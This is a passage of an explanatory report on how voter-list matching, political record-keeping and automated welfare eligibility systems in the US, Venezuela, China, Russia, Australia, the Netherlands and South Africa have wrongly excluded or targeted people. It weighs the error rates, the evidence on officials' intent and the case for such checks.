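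About 5,000 people appealed to the state police, who found that roughly half had no Florida felony conviction. That share can't be applied to the whole list, because innocent people were more likely to appeal and some of those without a Florida conviction may have had one elsewhere. Nobody knows how many eligible people lost their vote, but the political stakes were clear afterwards. Black voters made up 66% of the alleged felons in Miami-Dade, Black Floridians favoured Al Gore by more than nine to one, and George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes, and with it the presidency.

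DBT testified that it did not match on race. Consistent with this, it linked a white teenager named Michael Jones to the Ohio conviction of a Black man with the same name. A rule that ignores race can still produce a list of mostly Black people if it draws on conviction records in which Black people are overrepresented. The Los Angeles Times found no evidence of an illegal conspiracy. The case is best described as tolerated error, because officials had a written warning and a stricter alternative before the election but kept the looser rule. Their plan to let counties catch the mistakes might have been a reasonable defence if they had given the counties a common way to do it.

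Missed matches can skew a list, just as false matches can. Florida drew up another felon list in 2004 but scrapped it that July after journalists found that it missed most felons who identified as Hispanic, the Sun Journal (2004) reported. The list also included people whose voting rights the state had already restored, many of them Black Democrats.

### Georgia's exact-match rule

Georgia used matching to admit new voters, so strict matching endangered eligible voters there, unlike in Florida, where a match counted against them and the danger was loose matching. A new registration had to agree exactly with the applicant's record at the state's driver services department or the Social Security Administration. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of matching methods, notes that a typing error, a variant spelling or an outdated record could put an application on hold.

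Small error rates add up under such a rule. If an office compares four fields, and each has an independent 1% chance of a slip in one file or the other, the chance that all four agree is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. Out of 100,000 genuine applicants, about 3,900 would fail the check because of these slips.

The same review cites work by the political scientist Ted Enamorado showing that the rule could mostly affect non-white voters. His work is evidence of an uneven effect but doesn't show what Georgia's officials intended. The state changed the rule slightly in 2019.

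### Crosscheck and the cost of preventing a double vote

The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck Program, which Kansas developed with three other states in 2005, looked for people registered in more than one state. It matched records that had exactly the same first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 it handled more than 45 million records and flagged over a million.

Goel and colleagues obtained the 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck sent to Iowa that year. Iowa had removed the Social Security digits for privacy but marked whether they matched, so the researchers could distinguish one person registered twice from two people with the same name and birthday. In 65% of pairs at least one number was missing, so neither the researchers nor an official could have made that distinction. Of the 34,900 pairs with both numbers, about three-quarters belonged to one person.

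Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older of two registrations with the same name and birth date if the last four digits of the Social Security number also matched and the middle names were consistent. Indiana wrote much of this advice into law but required only the name and birth date to match. The older registration is not always the outdated one. A voter may register in one state, move to another and come back. The dates may also not be comparable, because some states record when a registration began and others record when it last changed.

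Among the 25,987 pairs in which the digits agreed, both registrations were used to vote in 2012 in seven cases, and only the older one was used in 2,542. Cancelling the older registration would therefore have impeded more than 300 apparently legitimate votes for each double vote prevented, although some of these voters could have registered again in time.

The exact ratio is uncertain because it rests on seven double votes, some of which may be clerical errors. The same calculation for 2014 gives about 220 to one. Even if double voting had been ten times as common, the rule would still have obstructed far more legitimate votes than the double votes it prevented. Without the social security digits, it would have obstructed even more, because it would also have removed people who merely shared a name and date of birth with a stranger. By the earlier formula for weighing errors, a legislator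 who accepts the 2012 tradeoff treats one double vote as at least 300 times as harmful as one obstructed legitimate vote.

A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 against Indiana's use of Crosscheck data to remove people from its voter list immediately. Crosscheck stopped that December under the settlement of a lawsuit over how Kansas ran it. Current Department of Justice guidance lists matching on name and birth date alone as a possible violation of the 1993 Act.

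### Not voting and not replying: Ohio and Wisconsin

Ohio began one of its checks with voting records alone, without matching them against a second file. It sent a card to people who had not voted for two years, and removed those who neither replied nor voted during the Act's waiting period. Opponents argued that this amounted to removing people for not voting. In *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld the process, reasoning that Ohio removed only people who had also ignored the card. Other states have since adopted similar rules.

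The Court decided whether the process was lawful, not whether it accurately identifies people who have moved. In an imaginary list of 100,000 voters, 10,000 have moved away and no longer vote there. If a third of the other 90,000 also don't vote for two years, the office sends 40,000 cards, and three-quarters of them go to people who still live at their address. Anyone who then votes even once during the waiting period stays on the list. Ohio removes only people who have missed at least three federal general elections in a row, so the rule probably changes few election results in the short run. It matters most to occasional voters who want to vote again after a long gap.

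Wisconsin had better evidence that people had moved, but its exemption from the 1993 Act let it remove those who didn't reply within weeks. A state under the Act would probably have marked them inactive and let them keep voting. Huber and colleagues measured the errors in a random sample of the special poll books. The sample listed 60,145 suspected movers, of whom 1,695 voted at the address they had supposedly left. Weighted to the whole state, this was 3.5% of those listed. Adding those who voted there under a new registration number gave the minimum of about 4% mentioned earlier.

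Among suspected movers who voted somewhere in Wisconsin, the estimate is about 9%, which is probably too high because people who voted from a new address are harder to track.

The second approach also helps test the gap by race because it counts only suspected movers who voted, so higher turnout among minority voters would not by itself produce a gap. In this group, more than 21% of Black and 17% of Hispanic voters voted at the flagged address, against about 10% of white voters. Asian voters showed no clear difference from white voters. The researchers had to estimate each person's race. Comparing people within the same municipality shrank the gap by about a third, so differences between cities and small towns explain only part of it.

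### The case for checking the lists

Unchecked voter lists also have problems. About 8.7% of Americans moved in 2022, and few of them told their old election office. According to Morse and colleagues, voters' own requests accounted for only 2.6% of removals between 2022 and 2024. The best evidence they could find, though dated, suggests that one voter in ten is registered at an old address. Election offices waste money mailing material to people who have moved, and those people may not be registered where they now live.

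Conservative groups put more emphasis on the risk of fraud. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that someone who moves every year could be eligible to vote in three or four places at once because of the long waiting period. It counts over 4.7 million inactive voters in the swing states that report figures. In *The Double Voting Problem*, the Heritage Foundation endorses a remark by Paul Pate, Iowa's chief election official, that "one fraudulent vote is too many", because it cancels out a lawful one. The loophole is real, but the Iowa data suggest that very few people use it.

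Public confidence is a separate argument for keeping accurate lists, however much fraud there is. In survey results that Goel and colleagues cite, about a quarter of Americans thought that people voted more than once commonly or occasionally, and another fifth were unsure. The Supreme Court has worried that such beliefs keep honest citizens from voting. An accurate list could reassure some of them. Careless reporting of matches has the reverse effect, as when Crosscheck announced 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 2013, a figure that included pairs of records belonging to different people.

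Many people on both sides of the lawsuits accept that the lists need upkeep. Sophia Lin Lakin, a voting-rights lawyer and a critic of purges, told Congress that responsible maintenance is appropriate and necessary. Morse and colleagues argue that officials can protect both access and accuracy. They propose copying social security numbers from driving-licence files into voter records, replacing obsolete computers and encouraging states to share data under common standards. They would also let offices act sooner on well-documented moves and have them act more slowly on doubtful ones. A task force of 41 state and local election officials from 26 states unanimously endorsed the plan.

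Huber and colleagues likewise say states should keep using ERIC, the data-sharing body behind Wisconsin's list. They want offices to contact voters more than once, to treat a returned postcard as better evidence of a move than silence, and to keep sending election notices to people they have marked inactive. They also want ERIC's secrecy rules to allow outside evaluation.

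## 2004 to 2026: governments that used records and permits against opponents

Governments outside the United States have used accurate records against people whose politics or protests they disliked, and some officials said so openly. In the American disputes over voter lists, bad matches and unanswered letters caused most of the harm, and officials' motives were often unclear. Nobody has proved that the automated welfare failures of the same years had a partisan purpose.

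### Venezuela's petition signers

Venezuela's 1999 constitution lets voters recall a president by referendum once half the term is over, if 20% of them sign a petition. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) recounts how opponents of President Hugo Chávez organised three petitions. The Supreme Court stopped the first, which asked for a non-binding vote. The electoral council rejected the second because people had signed it too early in Chávez's term. For the third, voters had to sign at one of the council's 2,700 stations over four days in late 2003, and nearly 3.5 million did. The council said it couldn't verify 1.2 million of the signatures and gave those voters four days in May 2004 to sign again. More than half came back, which was enough to force a referendum. Chávez won it that August with 59% of the vote.

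Signing, unlike voting, was public, and the government made sure people knew it. A billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." Luis Tascón, a legislator who managed Chávez's campaign, posted the signers' names on his website, saying this would let citizens check whether anyone had forged their signature. Human Rights Watch's *Political Discrimination* accepts that publishing a petition can be legitimate but objects to what government agencies did with the names.

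Chávez's supporters then built a program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. An official could enter a person's identity card number and see whether that person had signed the third petition, as well as their address, date of birth and record of participation in social programmes. Hsieh and colleagues date the program to spring 2004, while Human Rights Watch dates it to the 2005 congressional elections. Maisanta was a lookup tool that did not score people or refuse them anything, but it gave any office with a copy a quick way to search millions of signatures.

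People made the decisions, sometimes crudely. At FOGADE, a government banking agency, pro-government employees and a senior personnel official rated the political leanings of more than 500 staff from 1, for a hard-line supporter, to 6, for "radical political opposition", and noted who was on Tascón's list. The agency then fired 80 people, all of them rated as opponents, according to former employees. Its president said on television that he would replace them with officials who "adhered to the government project". Shortly before the firings, he had decreed that every employee was a political appointee whom he could dismiss without cause. A court later ruled that they were civil servants and ordered the agency to take several of them back.

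Most people had less evidence. Everyone knew about the list, but agencies almost never gave a formal reason for turning someone away. The National Council of Frontiers dismissed four of its 22 employees in March 2004 with letters that gave no grounds, and one of the four then found that they were the only employees who had signed. A state development agency stopped supplying medicines to a 98-year-old woman, and an official told her family that her signature was the reason. Like the Southern registrars who kept no record of why they failed people, these agencies left courts little evidence to examine.

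In April 2005, more than a year after ordering copies of the petition forms, Chávez told employers to "bury" the list. Prosecutors opened an investigation, but Human Rights Watch knew of no convictions. The advocacy group WOLA (2022) notes that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights eventually ruled against Venezuela over the persecution of signers.

### What a signature cost

Individual stories cannot show how common the reprisals were, so Hsieh and colleagues measured them by matching Maisanta, the government's own tool, to Venezuela's national household survey. The survey had no names, so they matched on date of birth, sex and parish. A parish had about 25,000 inhabitants on average, few enough that these details usually identified one person. Where several voters shared the same details, the researchers kept them only if all had made the same choice about signing. That left 145,937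 people, surveyed between 1997 and 2006.

The researchers found that before the petitions, signers earned about 9.5% more than non-signers, partly because they had more schooling. The gap was stable through 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5% relative to those of non-signers, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points (1.3 in the journal version, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues 2011). Signers also moved out of public-sector jobs and into informal work, which usually pays less.

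The most telling comparison is between people who signed the third petition, who lost about 9% of their earnings, and people who signed only the first or second, who had no detectable loss. Tascón's website had named both groups, but Maisanta showed signatures only from the third petition. If the losses had come from the economy getting worse for the kinds of people who disliked Chávez, both groups' earnings should have fallen. There was also no significant fall in earnings among non-signers who had more schooling, or who worked in the occupations and industries where signers were common.

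However, the earnings of third-petition signers had already fallen by about 3% in 2003 and 2004, before the software spread. This may have been early retaliation, since agencies were dismissing signers by March 2004, but the two groups' earnings could also have been diverging for other reasons. A separate survey of 1,248 people in 2008 gives some support to the retaliation explanation. Of those who had changed jobs since 2002, 10% said that politics played a part, though that is only about 17 people.

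The losses came after Chávez had won the referendum, so they cannot explain his victory. Their effect on later politics would have come through fear, and the researchers' model of the decision to sign shows how. Let *T* be the value a voter places on signing against the president, *P* the punishment for it, and π the probability that the president stays in office. Punishment follows only if he stays, so the voter signs when

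*T* > π*P*.

A government can therefore reduce the number of people who sign the next petition by making the punishment harsher or by appearing more difficult to remove from office. It also has to make sure people hear about the punishment, which may be why officials issued so many threats. The health minister called signing "an act of terrorism" and said doctors who had signed would lose their jobs, though he took this back the next day.

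The threat outlasted Chávez, who died in 2013. Human Rights Watch (2016) documented the firing of 16 tax officials who had signed a petition to recall his successor, Nicolás Maduro. When opponents sought another recall in 2022, a ruling-party leader announced that the party would ask for the signers' names. The number of people who decided not to sign would matter more for entrenchment than the lost wages, but nobody has measured it.

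### The homeland card

Maisanta already combined political records with records of social programmes. In 2017 the government introduced the "homeland" card, which ties voting history more directly to benefits, including subsidised food. At the 2018 presidential election, voters could scan their cards at "red points" that government supporters ran near polling stations.

A scan shows that someone turned up, but not whom she voted for. It can still influence her vote if she doubts that the ballot is secret or thinks her food depends on being seen to take part. Surveys have trouble measuring this influence. Cardholders might vote for the government more often than other people because they feel pressured, or because government supporters had more reason to get a card. Frightened people may also not tell an interviewer the truth about their vote. The card's effect on turnout and party choice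 is therefore much less certain than Maisanta's effect on earnings, even though the card is more directly connected to elections.

### Red health codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 several rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan stopped paying out cash, and hundreds of depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their savings. China was then controlling Covid-19 with a phone app that gave each person a coloured code. Infected people and their close contacts got a red code, which barred them from public places.

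In June the depositors' codes began turning red. The state-run Global Times reported that one man's code changed after he scanned a QR code for a Zhengzhou station exit that someone had shared in a chat group. A woman's code turned red although she had not left her home in another city. Most of the codes changed on a Monday when depositors had planned to gather in Zhengzhou.

The city's Communist Party discipline body found that two officials had made the decision. SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* names them as Feng Xianbin, a deputy secretary of the city party's politics and law committee, and Zhang Linlin, the head of the city's Youth League. Both held senior posts in the city's pandemic command, and three other officials carried out their instructions. According to the news site Sixth Tone, 1,317 depositors received red codes, 446 of them in Zhengzhou. The officials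 chose whom to block, and the app enforced their choice because anyone checking codes at a door would see the same red as for an infected person.

The scheme came to light quickly because the red codes showed on the targets' phones at once, the targets were already in touch with one another, and many could show that they had followed the local Covid rules. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that the investigation began after depositors complained online and to the media. All five officials were punished within about a week, but depositors reported new red codes the following month.

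The purpose is as well documented here as in Venezuela, but it was to stop a protest about money. The depositors were not an opposition party, and no election was at stake. Local officials needed only a handful of people to turn a public health system against a chosen group. Higher authorities punished them once the story was public, but that is little evidence of what happens when the order comes from the top.

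### Russia's draft register

Russia's electronic draft register is openly coercive, though its declared targets are men who avoid military service, not critics of the government. A law of April 2023 created "temporary measures" to make men answer a summons, according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as 'nonsense'* (2026). Once an enlistment office posts a summons in the register, the law automatically bans the man from leaving the country until he reports. If he hasn't reported 20 days after the deadline, the law also bans him from driving, registering a vehicle, taking out loans, buying or selling property, and registering as self-employed or as a sole trader.

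The authorities have applied these measures unevenly. At the end of 2025, most people who received a summons could still leave the country, according to a lawyer quoted in Meduza's *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025). The other bans were mostly not enforced. One man living abroad was notified of restrictions but could still take out loans. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with government links, reports that the system issues bans on driving and property registration, but a notice of a ban does not prove that banks or traffic police act on it.

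The travel ban was having more effect by 2026. Between 18 and 31 August, 73 conscripts who had tried to cross the border contacted the rights group Idite Lesom, and 23 of them, nearly a third, had been unable to leave. The share among all conscripts may be lower, because men with problems are more likely to contact such a group. In some cases the ban appeared only during the border check.

Idite Lesom also reported a false rejection, described in The Moscow Times' *Russia begins restricting reservists' travel abroad* (2026). A 24-year-old reservist had answered a summons in November 2025, but the register recorded that he had not appeared. Because of that entry, his enlistment office banned him from leaving the country. He saw no notice of the ban in the register before his trip and learned of it at passport control in Krasnodar.

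Notaries have begun to enforce the register too. In September 2026, notaries in Moscow and the Samara region refused to certify powers of attorney for draft-age men unless they showed their records from it. Rights groups said the notaries had no authority to ask for the records, and the national notary chamber said through its hotline that it had issued no such instruction, according to Meduza's *Some Russian notaries won't certify powers of attorney for draft-age men* (2026). Within days, the chamber sent its regional branches a letter about restrictions on men aged 18 to 30, according to The Moscow Times' *Notaries ordered to check draft-age Russians' military registration* (2026).

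The register may also let favoured people avoid summonses. After hackers attacked its developer, the investigative outlet iStories reported that someone with access could quietly delete men's records and cancel their summonses. It is unclear whom this was meant to protect. These cases do not show that enlistment offices single out government critics, but a system that can use one summons to stop a man leaving the country would make that easy.

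### Licences and registrations for Russian exiles

A Russian law of August 2026 is much more plainly aimed at political opponents. It applies to people abroad who are evading punishment for a crime or for certain administrative offences, including "discrediting" the army, calling for sanctions, breaking the rules for "foreign agents" and taking part in an "undesirable organisation". Russia has widely used many of these provisions against anti-war activists, journalists and political opponents who left after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Targeting Exiled Russians Convicted in Absentia* (2026).

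Russia's prosecutor general or a deputy can add a name to a register that the Justice Ministry keeps and shares with the police, the tax service, the central bank and other agencies. A listed person cannot obtain a licence, and agencies suspend any that person already holds. Other penalties include frozen assets and bans on driving, borrowing and registering a business. Officials choose whom to list, but a senior legislator told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the restrictions then apply automatically (*Putin introduces restrictions for offenders hiding abroad*, 2026).

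The law also lets a decision about an organisation affect individuals. The state declares a group undesirable, fines someone for taking part in it, and can then withdraw that person's licence if he has left the country without paying. Each step follows from the one before, so an official who cancels a trading licence need not make any political judgement.

The government defends the law by arguing that nobody should escape a sentence by leaving the country. Supporters point out that other countries refused more than 100 Russian extradition requests in the past year, including for people accused of terrorism and corruption. That argument is stronger for ordinary fugitives than for people whose offence was criticising the war. The speaker of parliament, Vyacheslav Volodin, denied that the law persecutes the opposition, but he called people who have left and harm the country "traitors", which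 comes close to conceding that their politics are the issue.

### An American rule on employers

The United States came close to applying a contested test of this sort to student debt. Under Public Service Loan Forgiveness, the government cancels the rest of a federal student loan after the borrower makes 120 monthly payments while working in public service. By April 2026 the programme and related schemes had cancelled $93.4 billion for about 1.25 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Service Loan Forgiveness* (2026). Most charities counted as public service employers, whatever their cause.

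In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a change to Public Service Loan Forgiveness, saying the programme had sent tax money to "activist organizations" that harmed national security and American values. The Education Department's final rule that October excluded any employer with a "substantial illegal purpose". The grounds included helping people break immigration law, supporting terrorism, some medical treatment of children, and a pattern of breaking state laws against trespass or public nuisance. An employer that failed to certify on the form that it did none of these things would lose its status as a qualifying employer. For other employers, the education secretary would decide whether they had more likely than not done something on the list. Exclusion would last ten years, but the secretary could end it sooner if the employer filed an acceptable plan to change.

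So a nurse or a lawyer could lose credit towards loan forgiveness because of something her employer did. She might also have reason to avoid working for a group the administration disliked, even if the secretary never ruled against it.

The government argued that it was withholding a subsidy from lawbreakers. It compared the rule to the tax authority's long-standing power to deny charitable status to organisations that act against public policy. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1983 for schools that discriminated by race. The rule also barred the secretary from penalising an employer for constitutionally protected speech. This safeguard might have limited abuse, but the secretary would still have decided, without waiting for a conviction, whether a group critical of her own government had broken the law. After the courts ruled, a senior official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)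 that the department stood by a "commonsense policy".

Two federal courts struck down the rule on 30 June 2026, the day before it was due to take effect, so nobody lost loan forgiveness under it. Both held that Congress had defined public service by type of job and had given the secretary no power to pick among employers within a type. AACOM's *Federal Court Blocks Administration's Changes to Public Service Loan Forgiveness* (2026) reports that one court also found that the rule violated the First Amendment by tying forgiveness to whether an employer's work matched the administration's views. Unlike Venezuela's petition signers, employers had been able to sue within days because the department had to publish the rule in advance.

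By 25 August the department had taken the certification off its form but had not announced whether it would appeal. Congress could still write the test into the statute, which would remove the objection both courts agreed on but not the First Amendment objection.

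## 2013 to 2026: automated welfare decisions that wrongly excluded people

A court struck down the American loan-forgiveness rule before it cost any borrower money. In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, faulty automated welfare systems ran for years, and claimants often learned that a system had made a decision about them only when the state demanded money back. Most of the claimants had low incomes, and no government had named them as opponents. Their cases show how much harm an eligibility system can do without a political target. Later inquiries also produced unusually good evidence of what the people in charge intended.

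### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system cost $47 million, and the state's technology department said the system's design let it run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had deliberately given false information.

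She had ten days to answer, and the system treated a failure to reply as fraud, as federal judges later described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The state could then reclaim the benefits, add a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. Unlike Wisconsin's voters, who could register again at the polling place, Michigan's claimants had to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) summarises the state auditor's finding that many missed the deadline because the agency had not properly told them of the accusation.

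Many of the accusations arose because the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. A woman who earned $7,800 in six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, would appear to have earned $600 in every week that she claimed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also point to a fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

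Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in under two years. The agency first rechecked 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of the decisions were wrong, which meant more than 20,000 false accusations. By May 2017 it had also reviewed 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part and overturned 47.5% of them, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of those reversals. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but involving staff did not guarantee a sound decision.

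Local television reporters were among the first to warn that Michigan's unemployment agency was wrongly accusing people of fraud. By April 2016 they had spent about a year reporting on innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Claimants and the car workers' union sued in April 2015, and that August the agency stopped letting the computer make fraud findings alone. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

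### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia made the same arithmetical mistake on a national scale. Its Department of Human Services had the earnings that claimants reported each fortnight, while the tax office had their total earnings for the year. Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what each person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income and demanded repayment if they could not, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out.

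Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining 13. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefit. Her average is

(13 × A$2,000) / 26 = A$1,000.

The software therefore treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. If a simplified benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

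Another claimant might earn A$2,000 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefit, report none of it, and earn nothing for the rest of the year. He would not be entitled to any benefit and would owe A$7,150. His average fortnightly income over the year is also A$1,000, so the software gives him the same debt of A$5,850. Averaging cannot distinguish the honest claimant from the dishonest one because it discards the information about when they earned their money.

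The method works only for people with steady earnings all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy that the assumption of steady earnings is wrong for many people without standard full-time jobs. It is especially wrong for students, because Australia's tax year and academic year do not coincide.

Claimants also struggled to find out what they had to disprove. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the department's letters had no telephone number for some periods, and they did not explain how the debt had arisen. The department told people to submit payslips and bank statements online. It pursued supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to find payslips more than five years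 old.

In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, recalls in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (Wilkie, 2023) that he was hearing from frightened constituents by 2016 and alerted ministers and the Ombudsman. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals also rejected the method in numerous cases, but the department kept using it for other claimants.

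The department paused Robodebt in January 2017. The Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, investigated the scheme and concluded that April that it complied with the law. The scheme resumed and continued until late 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, said that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior social services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

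Australia's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government refunded what it had collected and cancelled the rest. Claimants received about A$112 million under a settlement in 2022, and in June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the new money. The average payment is A$3,800, but people who asked for an individual assessment may have to wait until mid-2028 or later. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

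### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents must cover part of the cost. From 2013 the office used a self-learning risk model to score applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials were not told why a file had scored highly. For part of the time it was in use, the model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

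A check could ruin a family because the tax office could reclaim the whole year's benefit if a parent had left out a document or could not show that she had paid her full share. For example, a family that received €12,000 but could prove it had paid only €1,300 of its €1,500 share could have to repay the full €12,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this practice until October 2019.

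An algorithm was only part of the cause of the Dutch child benefit scandal, although NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the scandal to one. Tax officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them, often without evidence against a particular family. The repayment rule came from the tax office's interpretation of the law, which judges accepted. A fairer risk model would have changed which families were checked, but families would still have owed enormous debts for small faults.

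Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised in March 2017 that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of the same group that August, and two members of parliament and several journalists kept pressing for documents. By February 2026 Palmen was the minister responsible for redress and was reporting to parliament on the progress of compensation (Palmen, 2026).

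The Dutch government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and those who can prove larger losses receive more, according to Kiddie.nl's *Kabinet wil aanvullende schaderoutes voor gedupeerde ouders kinderopvangtoeslag verder uitbreiden*. By early 2024 the state had also taken over or cancelled €887 million of debts and arrears. The government aims to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) responds to questions from parliament about newspaper reports that some people may have received too much compensation.

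### South Africa's relief grant and American Medicaid

South Africa created its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, early in the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about $23, to working-age adults with almost no income. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and software checked their bank accounts and several government databases.

The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The limit is currently R624 a month, so a man who received R700 to pass on to his sister would fail the check. The databases were often out of date. University researchers estimated in 2021 that old unemployment records led to the rejection of about 35% of eligible claimants. Applicants could appeal but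 could not submit new evidence, which made mistakes hard to correct. Campaigners told judges in 2026 that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026).

Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. The software cannot account for all of the drop, because the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 in April. It raised the limit to R624 later that year after a lawsuit, and by March 2023 approvals had risen to 8.3 million.

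In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, high court judge Twala (2025) struck down several of the grant's rules, including those on the bank and database checks. He ruled that the government used the database checks with an "ulterior purpose" of keeping out eligible people, and that it persisted with the bank checks to save money. He based this partly on the government's conduct, since it kept using databases that officials knew were inaccurate and budgeted for 10.5 million people when more than 18.3 million qualified. The Treasury denied any improper purpose and said the checks were meant to exclude people who did not qualify.

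The government appealed. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026 but had not ruled by late November. About eight million people receive the grant while the ruling is pending.

In the United States, at least 25 states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run the computer systems that control access to Medicaid and other benefits. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, found that Michigan's system had wrongly refused disabled people coverage or steered them into more limited coverage. Marie Noon, who has a rare form of arthritis, qualified under a programme for disabled adults who work, but the system did not register her disability and rejected her for earning too much. She paid hundreds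 of dollars for medicines before a lawyer got the decision overturned.

Deloitte said it had found no system faults that routinely caused such denials, and Michigan said it knew of no widespread problem. Individual cases can't show how common the errors are. Pradhan and colleagues found similar problems in Tennessee and Texas, though Deloitte says it builds each system to the state's specifications. The states are now rushing to rewrite these systems to apply new federal Medicaid rules, and Pamela Herd, who studies administrative burden, expects them to come under great strain.

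### The case for automated checks

Speed is the strongest argument for automation, especially in an emergency. More than 16 million South Africans benefited from the relief grant in its early stages. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, a government lawyer told the appeal judges that the system held about 15 million people and that processing them by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". Automatic decisions can also spare claimants paperwork, as they did in most successful Medicaid renewals.

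These benefits do not require software to make every refusal. An agency can let software approve people whose records are clear and have staff examine the rest, with power to call an employer or accept new evidence. This costs more and slows decisions in doubtful cases, but it limits the damage from wrong data because staff can question a faulty record before it leads to a debt. Staff need time and information to do this well, as Michigan's 47.5% reversal rate suggests.

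Software also has the advantage that, unlike a Louisiana registrar, it gives the same answer to two people with identical records. But it repeats any mistake for everyone it processes. A clerk who misunderstood how to treat seasonal wages would harm the people on her own caseload, and a colleague might notice that her decisions were different, whereas Robodebt applied one misunderstanding to the whole country.

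Weak checks also harm people. State auditors found that Michigan's unemployment agency paid benefits to dead people during the pandemic (WCMU, *House lawmakers hear from state unemployment agency over 5th pandemic-related audit*, 2024). The agency said a later crackdown led to charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and the recovery of more than $90 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues*, 2023). Honest claimants suffered too when the agency paid them by mistake and then asked for the money back. In a letter to the auditors, the agency's director, Dale (2023), said it had worked to waive over half a billion dollars of such overpayments. She still blamed MiDAS for many of the agency's troubles, and the state had hired Deloitte to replace that system for $78 million.

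Even critics of these schemes accept that the state must check claims. Twala agreed that the relief grant needed safeguards against fraud, provided they were reasonable and fair. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the rules behind automated decisions, giving people a clear way to challenge those decisions, and having an independent body audit them. It did not call for an end to automation. Several governments have since passed laws on the subject.

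### What the inquiries found about intent

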